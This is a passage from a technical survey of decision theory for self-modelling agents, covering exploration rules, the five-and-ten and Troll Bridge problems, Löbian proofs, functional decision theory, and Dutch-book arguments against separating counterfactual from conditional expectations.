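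Suppose the agent now has an epsilon-chicken rule with a threshold of 5%, and that on 5% of rounds it would pay if it received the letter. Disasters are so rare that about 98% of the letters would then be sent because the agent was going to pay. The agent learns this from experience, so whenever it sees a letter, it is 98% confident that it will pay. Refusal then has a probability of 2%, which is below the threshold, so the rule makes the agent refuse. The agent therefore cannot remain willing to pay on 5% of rounds.

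The agent's confidence that it will pay instead stays close to 95%, the highest level the rule allows. If disasters occur independently of the agent's changes of mind, this happens when it is disposed to pay on about 1.9% of rounds. On the other 98%, the blackmailer predicts a refusal and sends no letter unless there has been a disaster. The agent loses about 10 dollars a round, far less than an agent that always pays would lose.

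Refusing is the right policy, and the agent is disposed to refuse on most rounds. But it rates paying as the better response and refuses only because it is too confident that it will pay. It also pays after 95% of the letters it receives.

The same rule fails badly in the transparent-box variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose an accurate predictor puts a million in one box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when it sees the money. The agent then sees a full box only on rounds when it will leave the other one, so each full box makes it more confident that it will take only the full box. Eventually its confidence passes the rule's limit, and the rule would make it take both boxes if it saw the money. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent sees only a finite number of full boxes and gets empty ones from then on.

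### Exploring only when the information is worth it

An agent could instead try an unfamiliar action only when it expects to gain enough from what it learns. Demski calls this VOI-exploration, after "value of information". Suppose an agent knows that one bill is worth 5 dollars and thinks that another, which it has never tried, has a 10% chance of being worth 10 dollars and a 90% chance of being worthless. The unfamiliar bill has an expected value of 1 dollar, so an agent with only one choice to make should take the 5. If the agent has 100 choices, trying the unfamiliar bill once costs it 4 dollars on average, but there is a 10% chance that it will then earn an extra 5 dollars on each of the remaining 99. That chance is worth 49.50 dollars, so the agent should try the bill.

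By the same reasoning, an agent should not press the world-destroying button if it thinks the button might work, since there would be no later rounds in which to use the information. The drawback is a weaker guarantee of learning. If the agent is wrongly certain that the unfamiliar bill is worthless, it sees nothing to gain from trying it and never discovers its mistake.

According to Demski, a proof that such an agent learns well would probably have to assume that the agent gets enough feedback about utility and that the world contains no traps, meaning actions that do irreparable damage. A modest theorem would assume that the agent is nearly certain there are no traps, and is right. A stronger one would show that only a belief in traps can keep a sufficiently patient agent from exploring enough. The proof would probably also have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, because if payoffs depend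 on how the agent tends to choose, it cannot learn from experiments alone what would have happened had it chosen differently. Demski presented these results as open problems.

Value of information (VOI) doesn't solve the divide-by-zero problem either. To decide whether an untried action is worth trying, an agent needs some estimate of what it might yield, and conditional expectation provides none for an action of probability zero. Demski proposes VOI-exploration for agents whose counterfactual expectations are separate from their conditional ones, so they can value an action even if they are certain not to take it.

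### Agents that predict their own actions

Two theories from 2025 keep conditional expectation without forcing the agent to explore, by giving every action a positive probability in the agent's initial beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are whole universes, each including the agent itself, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe. It plans by conditioning on each action it might take, partly because this lets it cooperate with copies of itself and partly because today's predictive AI models also estimate conditional probabilities.

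The calculation fails if the agent's model of itself gives an action probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning the agent gives a positive probability to every finite sequence of actions and observations. Including one hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

This avoids the losses from exploring, but it doesn't make the expectations reasonable. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses. Under the main one, it always takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars. Under the other, its actions are random, and each yields 0, 5 or 10 dollars with equal probability. When the agent considers taking the 10, it has to discard the main hypothesis, so it expects an average of 5 dollars. That is no more than it expects from taking the 5, even if taking the 10 would always yield 10 dollars.

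Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial beliefs give enough weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own actions. But the theorem applies to the events the agent actually experiences. An agent that always takes the $5 learns to predict accurately that it will take the $5 and get $5, and it may still be wrong about what it would get if it took the $10.

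They also review work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer on agents that model only their surroundings. Such agents can keep false beliefs about actions they never take. These beliefs do little harm in repeated games where the players know their own payoffs and can see each other's moves. If the players' initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play still approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. This guarantee fails in more general settings where agents have to learn what their actions yield. An agent may then be convinced that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never discover a better action.

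Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as coming from outside the environment. The variant, joint AIXI, uses a single universal probability distribution to predict both its actions and its observations. This distribution gives every finite sequence a positive probability, so joint AIXI can condition on any action.

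Joint AIXI's predictions can still be bad. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, to the agent as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions that no computer program could generate, joint AIXI never reliably learns this pattern. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. AIXI's usual model of its environment does learn the pattern. The joint distribution loses some probability to programs that stop producing output, and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would ever produce such a sequence.

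## The Troll Bridge problem

Slepnev's bounded agent accepts the first utility it proves for an action and makes sure that any competing proof is vastly longer. At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Scott Garrabrant conjectured a similar general principle, that if "P → Q" has a much shorter proof than "P → not Q", then Q is a genuine counterfactual consequence of P, meaning that Q would be true if P were.

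The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem do not refute this conjecture. They depend on a proof that the agent does not take the 10, which makes it equally easy to prove that the 10 yields 0 and that it doesn't. Neither of these two proofs is much shorter than the other, so the conjecture does not apply. Garrabrant did not define "much shorter" or "genuine". The participants at first expected to find a counterexample quickly, but after many failed attempts they nicknamed the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

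### A short proof of the wrong answer

Sam Eisenstat, another researcher in this field, then found a counterexample and set it out in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. It uses these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
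```

The agent is a simplified modal UDT. It takes action 2, because PA cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that action 1 yields 10. Since PA is in fact consistent, one would expect action 1 to have yielded 10. But PA proves that it yields 0. In outline, the proof supposes that the agent takes action 1 and continues as follows:

1. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
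2. PA can check that the search succeeds, so PA also proves "A() = 1".
3. PA therefore proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. This happens only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system does that. So PA is inconsistent, and U() returns 0.

PA does not prove the opposite, "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0", because in a model where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds and action 1 yields 0. By Garrabrant's conjecture, the agent would therefore have got 0 if it had taken action 1. PA also proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent, so the conjecture implies that arithmetic would have been different if the agent had taken that action. Eisenstat grants that one might be unsure what would have happened, but finds it surprising that a theory of counterfactuals should give the less plausible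 answer with certainty.

Proof lengths can be compared only if the proofs exist. Eisenstat addresses this with a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to a certain length. PA can then prove "A() ≠ 1" by tracing the agent's computation to the end, which also gives a proof of "A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0". Any such proof must be long, because the agent would take action 1 if it found a proof of "A() ≠ 1" within its limit. The proof that action 1 yields 0 stays fairly short as the limit grows.

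Eisenstat traces the error to the first step of the proof, which goes from the action back to what the search must have found, even though the search causes the action. This step is logically valid, but it is not how people work out what would have happened. Causal models avoid it by cutting an action's links to its causes. Eisenstat's example shows that researchers do not yet have a good equivalent for logical facts.

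Fallenstein's variant of the five-and-ten problem is also a counterexample to the conjecture. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presents a revised conjecture that uses proof lengths to measure the distance from a set of axioms to a statement, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. Even so, *Counterfactual Induction* later built the proof-length idea into a variant of logical induction, which gives definite answers about impossible worlds but has to replace ordinary probabilities with something more general.

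### The bridge

Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, published in 2019, retells Eisenstat's example as a story. An agent wants to get across a river. It can cross by a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying off the bridge 0:

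```
U():
    if A() = cross: return −10 if PA is inconsistent, otherwise 10
    otherwise return 0
```

Suppose the agent is modal UDT and considers crossing first in each round of its search. Let X be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". PA proves X as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. PA can prove that staying yields 0, so the search stops at that proof or earlier. To cross, the agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
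3. No crossing has two different utilities, so that proof and the proof of X together show that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can then prove anything about crossing, including that it yields 10. This is the first sentence the agent looks for, so PA also proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

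If PA also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0, it would be inconsistent for the reason given in steps 3 and 4. Since PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof. It finds the proof that staying yields 0, so it stays.

Demski's post doesn't spell out step 4, which readers supplied in the comments. One of them also noticed that Demski applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses, though the theorem does not generally hold under a supposition. The steps above avoid this problem by applying the theorem to X as a whole, which contains the supposition as its "if" part.

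Demski objects to the agent's reason for staying off the bridge, not to the decision itself. Staying off makes sense, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on PA's proofs can't establish that. But the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain of an explosion. It also reasons as if crossing would make PA inconsistent, although its choice can't change what follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

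### Weighing the risk

One would expect an agent that uses probabilities to do better. If it thinks an explosion is unlikely, it should accept the risk for the sake of the 10. Demski tests this with an agent that follows the zero-probability rule from the previous section. It gives probability 0 to everything its logic refutes, and decides like this:

```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0, cross
    if P(stay) = 0, stay
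    otherwise take the action with the higher conditional expectation
    (in a tie, stay)
```

For this agent, crossing because of the first line counts as dumb, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let X again be the sentence that crossing yields −10, and suppose that the agent's logic proves X. The agent is then certain of X, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. If it still crosses, the only possible reason is that P(cross) = 0, so the bridge explodes. So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays.

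The size of the loss makes almost no difference. Demski points out that the agent still refuses to cross if an explosion costs only 0.000001. With 10 to gain, crossing would then be worth the risk unless an explosion was more than ten million times as likely as a safe crossing. But the agent has proved that crossing ends in an explosion, so it compares −0.000001 with 0 and ignores the possible gain of 10.

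Confidence in its own logic doesn't help the agent either. It may be 99.999% sure that the first line of its program will not make it cross. But it has proved that it crosses only if that line applies, so it stays in all of those favourable cases. When it calculates the expected utility of crossing, it discards them and considers only the remaining 0.001%, in which the bridge always explodes. This is a clearer failure than that of the proof-based agent, which cannot weigh risks at all.

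The agent in this example knows every consequence of its beliefs, and some readers thought a more realistic agent would avoid the problem. An agent that is unsure about logic might estimate a 99% chance of crossing safely, and cross. Demski replied that even this agent would become certain of X once it found the proof, and would abandon its 99% estimate. One of these readers then asked whether the argument for X still works if the agent can find only finitely many proofs, since Löb's theorem concerns everything that PA can prove. Demski pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded agents, but granted that it requires further assumptions because a limited search might not find the right proof.

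### Learning from experience

If the bridge is safe, an agent that sometimes crosses at random should be able to discover this. But a random crossing is not made for a good reason, and Demski argues that in the corresponding problem for an exploring agent, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses to explore.

Suppose that the agent flips a coin to decide whether to cross on a small fraction of rounds, and follows the program above on all others. If it has proved that crossing yields −10, it will cross only because of the coin or because P(cross) = 0. The bridge explodes in both cases, so the proof still works. Exploration also makes the agent's belief harder to correct, because every crossing it makes ends in an explosion. If it explores on 1% of rounds, it crosses on half of those and loses an average of 0.05 a round. It would earn an average of 9.85 if it also crossed on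 every round when it isn't exploring.

A logical inductor is slower to go wrong. An agent that uses one may start by crossing, get 10 again and again, and appear to have learned that the bridge is safe. According to Demski, it will eventually find the Löbian proof and stop. The 2019 post omits the argument for this, but *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski wrote in 2017, contains a sketch. There the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses while exploring:

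1. Suppose that by round n the inductor has a proof that crossing on that round leads to an explosion, and that the agent crosses.
2. If the agent is not exploring, it must have expected more from crossing than from staying.
3. If n is large enough, the inductor's probabilities respect a proof like this one, so the agent cannot have expected more from crossing.
4. The agent must therefore be exploring, and the bridge explodes.
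5. By Löb's theorem, on every sufficiently late round, crossing leads to an explosion. The agent accepts this and crosses only when it explores.

The earlier safe crossings don't contradict this conclusion, which concerns only later rounds. Later experience won't contradict it either, because from then on the agent crosses only when crossing is dangerous.

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and a reader doubted it. A logical inductor sets its probabilities through a market in which many small programs, called traders, bet on sentences. The reader asked what would happen if a trader that started with 90% of the money strongly favored crossing. Demski answered that if the market price of a sentence jumps to 1 as soon as someone proves it, this trader would lose its money the moment a proof against crossing appeared. If the price rose quickly but not immediately, step 3 might fail,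 though that would have surprised Demski. The inductor therefore probably stops crossing, but this has not been established.

Demski's 2017 post was mainly about a different way to use an inductor, in which an early, less informed stage chooses a policy for using what later stages learn. This handles Newcomb-like problems well because the early stage does not yet have information that is better ignored. But it only postpones the failure on the bridge, because the early stage will eventually be able to find the proof, however slowly it grows.

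For an agent that learns only by trial and error, without logical reasoning, success depends on its initial beliefs. If it starts out expecting a safe crossing, it will cross by choice, get 10 and continue. An agent that starts out pessimistic may never learn to cross, since the troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the agent explores. The agents above, by contrast, end up certain of an explosion whatever they believed at first.

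Demski considers a harsher troll, which blows up the bridge unless the agent already has a record of safe crossings. No learner can then succeed, because it would need the record to make its first safe crossing. This isn't a flaw in how the agent learns, since a person who gets burned every time they put a hand in the fire is right to stop. Troll Bridge is therefore a problem for agents that reason about their own logic, not a general objection to learning from experience.

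### The comparison with the Smoking Lesion

Troll Bridge resembles a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion in the body causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Someone who enjoys smoking loses nothing by it, since refraining will not remove the lesion. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend refraining anyway, because smoking is evidence that one has the lesion. The two problems correspond like this:

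| | Smoking Lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm that the fault leads to | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent refuses | Smoking is a sign of the lesion | Crossing implies inconsistency |

Demski attributes the similarity to how these agents evaluate actions. Under both evidential decision theory and proof-based decision theory, an agent adds "I take this action" to what it already knows and works out what follows. It treats its own choice as though someone had observed it. An observer who knows the agent's program and sees the agent step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion. One commenter suggested that the agent's counterfactuals are correct for such an observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding.

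The link between smoking and the lesion is part of the description of the Smoking Lesion problem and holds before anyone reasons about it, but the description of Troll Bridge does not link crossing with faulty logic. That link arises from the agent's reluctance to cross, which in turn depends on the link. Demski has elsewhere defended evidential decision theory against objections like the Smoking Lesion, but says those defences do not work against Troll Bridge.

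### Whether the agent's reasoning is faulty

One reader defended the proof-based agent by restating its argument in a way that sounds sensible. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that it is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that, so the agent decides not to cross. Demski agreed that the summary was fair but answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player then rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. This reasoning is bad because the player should work out the move's consequences before deciding whether only a poor player would make it.

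The reader replied that such an inference can be reasonable. Someone whose skill varies from day to day might notice that they tend to like a certain move on bad days, and avoid it because they would probably handle the following moves badly. Demski conceded this. The inference is faulty only if the prediction of later mistakes is the sole reason for thinking the move is a mistake, since the judgement then supports itself.

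The proof-based agent may have an independent reason to distrust crossing. It acts only on proofs, and it knows that the bridge's safety depends on something it cannot prove, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. Demski could imagine accepting this defence. It does not apply to the probabilistic agent, because that agent could cross as a calculated risk, and only the Löbian proof suggests that crossing would be a sign of bad reasoning.

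For the proof-based version, Demski says the crux is whether the agent is wrong to think that it controls the consistency of PA. Some defenders of proof-based decision theory think the agent is right. They argue that if an agent did something its own logic had ruled out, it would show that logic to be inconsistent, and they conclude that the problem is unfair. Even if we accept this, it's odd that the agent's certainty about the explosion rests only on its own acceptance of the proof.

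### How much depends on the details

Another reader objected that the result seems to depend on the agent's default action. If the agent crosses whenever its proof search fails, crossing no longer shows that it proved anything, and the argument for the explosion no longer works. Demski replied that it would still be worrying if the agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default. One can also change the troll so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent can then no longer think that it controls arithmetic, but it still refuses to cross because of a circular argument.

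The reader then described an agent that considers every possible utility, so that its default would not matter, and expected this agent to avoid the problem. Demski showed that it does not. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields at least 0, and the usual argument then applies. The reader agreed. For the same reason, the default makes no difference to the modal UDT agent described above.

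Changing the troll to suit each agent makes the problem look rigged. Demski defends this by arguing that the troll should apply a standard of bad reasoning that supporters of the agent's decision theory would accept. Someone who thinks proofs are the right way to judge actions should agree that proving a contradiction is bad reasoning.

One commenter proposed a more general troll, which blows up the bridge if the agent crosses despite being able to prove that crossing is bad. Almost any agent would then fail, even one that doesn't judge actions by what it can prove. Demski thought this troll begged the question, because it punishes any agent that doesn't let proofs settle what an action would lead to. The original problem is more revealing because the agent fails by its own standard.

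### Whether the agent could avoid the proof

The bridge would be safe if the agent crossed without thinking about it, and the proof that it isn't safe depends on the agent accepting it. A commenter on Demski's post said they would reason that they were generally sensible, decide to cross, and stop thinking there.

Demski asked how the agent would know when to stop reasoning. If it stops because it has seen the Löbian proof, it is too late. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, but its other beliefs need time to become reasonable. An agent that refuses to pursue certain lines of thought also cannot discover that it was mistaken about them.

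The commenter suggested that the agent might instead return to the beliefs it had before it found the proof, and mark that line of thought as forbidden. Demski objected that the agent may work out from the mark what it was supposed to forget. Even complete forgetting can do harm. Suppose a powerful being rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises that this is the arrangement. An agent that realises this and then forgets it will probably take one of the other actions and be punished.

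The commenter's proposal has one advantage. An agent that deliberately avoids certain proofs might cross because it avoided them, in which case crossing would no longer show that its logic had failed. That would block the usual argument, but the commenter acknowledged that a more complicated proof might still apply.

*Pitfalls with Proofs*, a 2022 retelling of the problem, led to a similar suggestion. A reader asked whether it would help if an agent regarded itself as fallible, so that a proof about its action made that action only 99.9% likely. According to the reply, this can block the Löbian proof but is ad hoc. The reply also quoted an objection by Demski. Making an agent's beliefs follow logic more closely normally improves them, and an agent whose beliefs fit its proofs only loosely can be exploited through bets. On the bridge, however, following logic more closely would make the agent's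 decisions much worse, and nothing in the theory of good reasoning explains why the bridge should be an exception.

### The dilemma for the chicken rule

All the Troll Bridge agents that reason by logic follow some version of the chicken rule, whether as an explicit step, through the order of their proof search, or through exploration. The rule blocks the spurious Löbian proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but it makes a different Löbian proof possible on the bridge. There, the agent can prove that it would cross only because of this rule or a similar failure of its logic, and the troll punishes those crossings.

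The rule also makes it harder for others to recognise that an agent is acting for a good reason. *Predictable Exploration* describes the chicken rule and exploration as ways of removing the logical links between an agent's action and anything that predicts it. The agent treats anything still linked to its action as an effect of that action. But some of the removed links are useful because they let a partner such as FairBot, or the troll, predict the agent.

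Demski thinks that abandoning the chicken rule because of Troll Bridge would be too severe, since the spurious proofs that the rule prevents are much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. Proof-length counterfactuals do not avoid the problem, since Demski regards them as a generalisation of the chicken rule, and Eisenstat devised Troll Bridge to refute them.

Troll Bridge may be too hard, and any agent that reasons about itself may be open to arguments of this kind. Demski uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals, and doesn't claim that such situations are likely in practice. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge and still gives probability 1 to everything it has proved. Such an agent would need counterfactual expectations that can differ from what its proofs imply.

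## Decision rules that separate counterfactuals from beliefs about one's own action

An agent might not need the chicken rule if it evaluated an action without adding "I take this action" to what it already knows.

### Putting an action in the agent's place

One alternative is substitution, which replaces the universe's call to the agent with each action in turn. In the version Benson-Tilsen describes, the agent looks for a proof of what the universe returns when a fixed policy π replaces A(). Spurious proofs don't arise, because PA cannot refute the true statement that a program written to return 10 returns 10. A() no longer appears in the sentence to be proved, so a proof about what A() does has no bearing on it.

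The method works only if the agent replaces itself everywhere. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, it misses a copy because the predictor is written differently. A universe can also depend on the agent by mentioning its program in a sentence. In Fallenstein's problem, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves "A() ≠ 1", in which case action 1 yields 0. Suppose an agent with an oracle replaces the calls to A() but leaves that sentence alone. If PA proves "A() ≠ 1", the agent values action 1 at 0 and takes action 2. PA can prove this, so it proves that if "A() ≠ 1" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A() ≠ 1", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

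If the agent also replaces the program named in the sentence, the question becomes whether PA proves that a program that returns 1 does not return 1. PA does not prove this, so the agent values action 1 at 10, takes it and gets 10.

Replacing the program everywhere can also mislead the agent, because other players may respond to how it reaches its decision. Suppose an opponent reads the agent's code and cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's. This opponent defects against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects. An agent that considers only these two replacements expects the opponent to defect in either case, so it defects too.

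### Cutting the graph

Causal decision theory makes a similar replacement in a model of the world, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, one cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets the node to the action being evaluated, and follows the remaining arrows to the utility. The calculation never divides by the probability of the action, so it gives a value even for an action the agent is certain not to take.

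Soares and Fallenstein object that it is unclear how to draw such a graph. An accurate description of a computer would contain many transistors but no single node for "the agent's action", and the agent might be spread over several machines. Cutting the graph at a physical action also leaves any copies of the agent unchanged, which is why the causal theory recommends defecting against an exact copy of oneself.

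Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, deal with copies by having the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even though neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

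In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that imagines its decision function returning "one box" expects the closed box to be full with 99% probability, so its expected payoff is $990,000. If it imagines the function returning "both boxes", its expected payoff is $11,000. In the Smoking Lesion problem, the lesion does not compute anything about the agent's decision, so the agent holds the risk of cancer fixed and smokes. To support this distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a follower of causal decision theory that can commit itself in advance. Before the predictor looks, it would commit to taking one box, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke.

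They also note that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box only if the agent isn't already certain that it will take both. Functional decision theory doesn't need this condition, because the agent can imagine a different output even if it is certain of its real one.

To turn this into a procedure, one could give the agent's algorithm its own node, with arrows to every action and prediction that depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein had described such a "logical graph" in 2015, along with the obstacles to building one:

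- A copy may be in another programming language, or its author may have disguised it.
- An opponent may match the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so a search for exact copies is not enough.
- Other algorithms may depend on the agent's choice without referring to it, for example through an imperfect model of the agent. It is unclear how changing one algorithm's output should change theirs.

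In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent's choice can depend on whether the graph has an arrow from its decision to the consistency of PA. Without that arrow, the agent can hold its opinion about PA fixed. An agent that is 99.999% sure PA is consistent then expects 0.99999 × 10 − 0.00001 × 10, or 9.9998, from crossing, so it crosses. But some defenders of proof-based decision theory think the agent does control whether its logic is consistent, so they would draw the arrow, and the graph itself doesn't justify either choice.

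### Counterfactual expectations as basic

Sam Eisenstat, who devised the original Troll Bridge problem, saw less need to find the correct counterfactuals first. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* explains this view by analogy with probability theory. The axioms of probability rule out incoherent combinations of beliefs, such as assigning a probability of 0.7 to both rain and no rain tomorrow, but they don't determine how likely rain is. A theory of counterfactuals could likewise treat them as subjective and look only for the constraints that a rational agent's counterfactuals must satisfy.

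Demski calls the most lenient theory of this kind permissive. It adds a basic expression C(A | B) to the agent's language, which means roughly "if B were true, A would be true". The one axiom it requires is:

```
if C(A | B) and B, then A
```

If the agent believes that it would get 10 dollars by taking the 10, and it takes the 10, then it must get 10 dollars. The axiom has no consequences for an action the agent does not take. A permissive agent can therefore be certain that it will take the 10 and still believe that taking the 5 would have yielded 5 dollars. It always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation, without a chicken rule or forced exploration.

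This freedom also blocks the usual Troll Bridge argument. In that argument, we suppose that the agent has proved X, the sentence that crossing leads to an explosion, and infer that the agent would cross only if its logic had failed. But a permissive agent may still expect 10 from crossing after proving X, because its counterfactuals don't have to follow its proofs, so it might cross because crossing looks best. Its crossing would not show that its logic had failed, so we can no longer derive X from the supposition that X is provable, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

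The axiom limits how far a counterfactual can depart from a proof. If the agent has proved X, it cannot both cross and be right that crossing would yield 10. So if it gives itself a 30% chance of crossing, it can assign at most 70% probability to "if I crossed, I would get 10". If it assigns the other 30% to an explosion, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 from crossing, which is enough to make it cross. If it gives itself a 90% chance of crossing, the same calculation gives −8. Demski leaves open which axioms would allow an agent to cross.

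A permissive agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. Demski would have it do so only when the information is worth the cost. But a test of one action may reveal nothing about the others. Take a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes, in which one box holds 1 dollar and the other holds 10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Two hypotheses about the payoffs compete:

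| Hypothesis | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causality | 10 × P(one box) | 1 + 10 × P(one box) |
| Logical causality | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the agent mostly believes the physical hypothesis and thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, so it expects 5 from one box and 6 from both. If it takes one box, it gets 10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But this does not refute the physical hypothesis. The agent concludes that the box was full, so taking both would have yielded 11. It will never observe the result of taking both on that round, so it can keep believing this forever.

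Demski imagines the agent's beliefs as prices in a market, as in a logical inductor. A trader who bet that taking both boxes would yield 1 loses that money when the price moves to 11. If the bet had been conditional on the agent taking both boxes, the trader would have got the money back. So the permissive agent may never learn to take one box, however often it tries. Demski had not checked whether the logical hypothesis could still profit through a cleverer trading strategy. Eisenstat once defended the agent's stubbornness, arguing that the predictor might reward one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment.

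### A bet against separate expectations

Demski rejects the permissive theory mainly because of a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts even though they guarantee a loss when taken together. A bookmaker can exploit any difference between an action's counterfactual expectation and its conditional expectation.

Suppose the agent in the small Newcomb's problem accepts the physical hypothesis and thinks it 20% likely that it will take one box. Its counterfactual expectation for one box is 10 × 0.2, or 2 dollars. Its conditional expectation is 10 dollars, because the predictor is perfect. A bookmaker then makes two offers:

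1. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells a bet for 1 dollar. If the agent takes one box, the bet pays its winnings minus 2 dollars; otherwise it pays nothing. The agent expects 8 dollars from the bet if it takes one box, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 8, or 1.60 dollars. It buys.
2. During the choice, the bookmaker offers 50 cents to buy the bet back. The agent now values everything by its counterfactual expectations. If it takes one box, it expects to win 2 dollars, so the bet would pay nothing. If it takes both, the bet is void. Either way, it prefers to have the 50 cents.

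The agent sells the bet whichever action it takes, and loses 50 cents with nothing in return. The bookmaker needs to know only the agent's two expectations and its probability of taking one box, all of which the agent also knows. If the counterfactual expectation were higher, the bookmaker would reverse the bet.

The argument depends on four premises:

- The agent gives a positive probability to the action on which its two expectations differ.
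- Before it chooses, it prices bets by its ordinary probabilities.
- While it chooses, it prices them by its counterfactual expectations.
- Buying or selling the bet changes nothing else, including how likely the agent is to take each action.

The first premise is about one action, so the argument requires only that action to have a positive probability. If the agent is certain it will take both boxes, the expectation conditional on taking one box is undefined, and the agent won't pay anything for the bet and loses nothing. If the agent thought it only 1% likely that it would take one box, its counterfactual expectation would be 10 cents and the bet would be worth just under 10 cents.

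Demski tried to extend the argument to actions of probability zero by having the bookmaker pay the agent to accept an unfavourable bet and later charge it to cancel the bet. The agent would rather take the action and pay the charge than take the action and keep the bet. But it does neither, so the bookmaker makes no sure profit.

One of Demski's reasons for accepting the first premise is that the chicken rule can keep every action's probability above zero, but this doesn't apply to agents meant to do without the rule. Demski also argues that real agents rarely know for certain what they will choose. This is a better reason because it doesn't depend on the rule.

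A reader objected that the source of the uncertainty matters. Suppose the 20% is the chance that forced exploration will make the agent take one box. When that happens, the agent can't decide whether to sell the bet, so it may still hold the bet and collect 8 dollars. It sells only when its own choice takes effect and it takes both boxes, which makes the bet worthless. A loss is therefore not guaranteed. Demski answered that a decision theory should give good advice even to agents that don't follow it perfectly, and that causal decision theory still advises this agent to sell the bet whatever it does.

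The fourth premise is open to Rabinowicz's objection to Levi that betting on one's own act gives one a new reason to perform it. Demski replies that the bookmaker can make the stakes too small to affect the choice, for example by dividing them by 1,000, but grants that this isn't completely convincing. Demski also allows that perhaps different laws of probability should apply to things an agent can influence.

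The agent also receives no new observation between the two offers, which weakens the defense that it sells because it knows more during the choice than before it. The agent would sell whichever action it considered, so it could have foreseen the sale and declined to buy the bet.

Other work reaches similar results. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) present a scenario in which a causal decision theorist makes a single choice that loses money on average, and they extend it to a Dutch book over time. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) examines the theory using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which asks how confident someone should be about a coin toss when they wake without remembering whether they have woken before. It attributes the theory's losses to letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence the decision. This is a problem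 for anyone who wants to drop the chicken rule, because an agent certain that it will take the 10 can value the 5 only by giving some weight to an outcome it knows is impossible.

### Expectations that agree in fact

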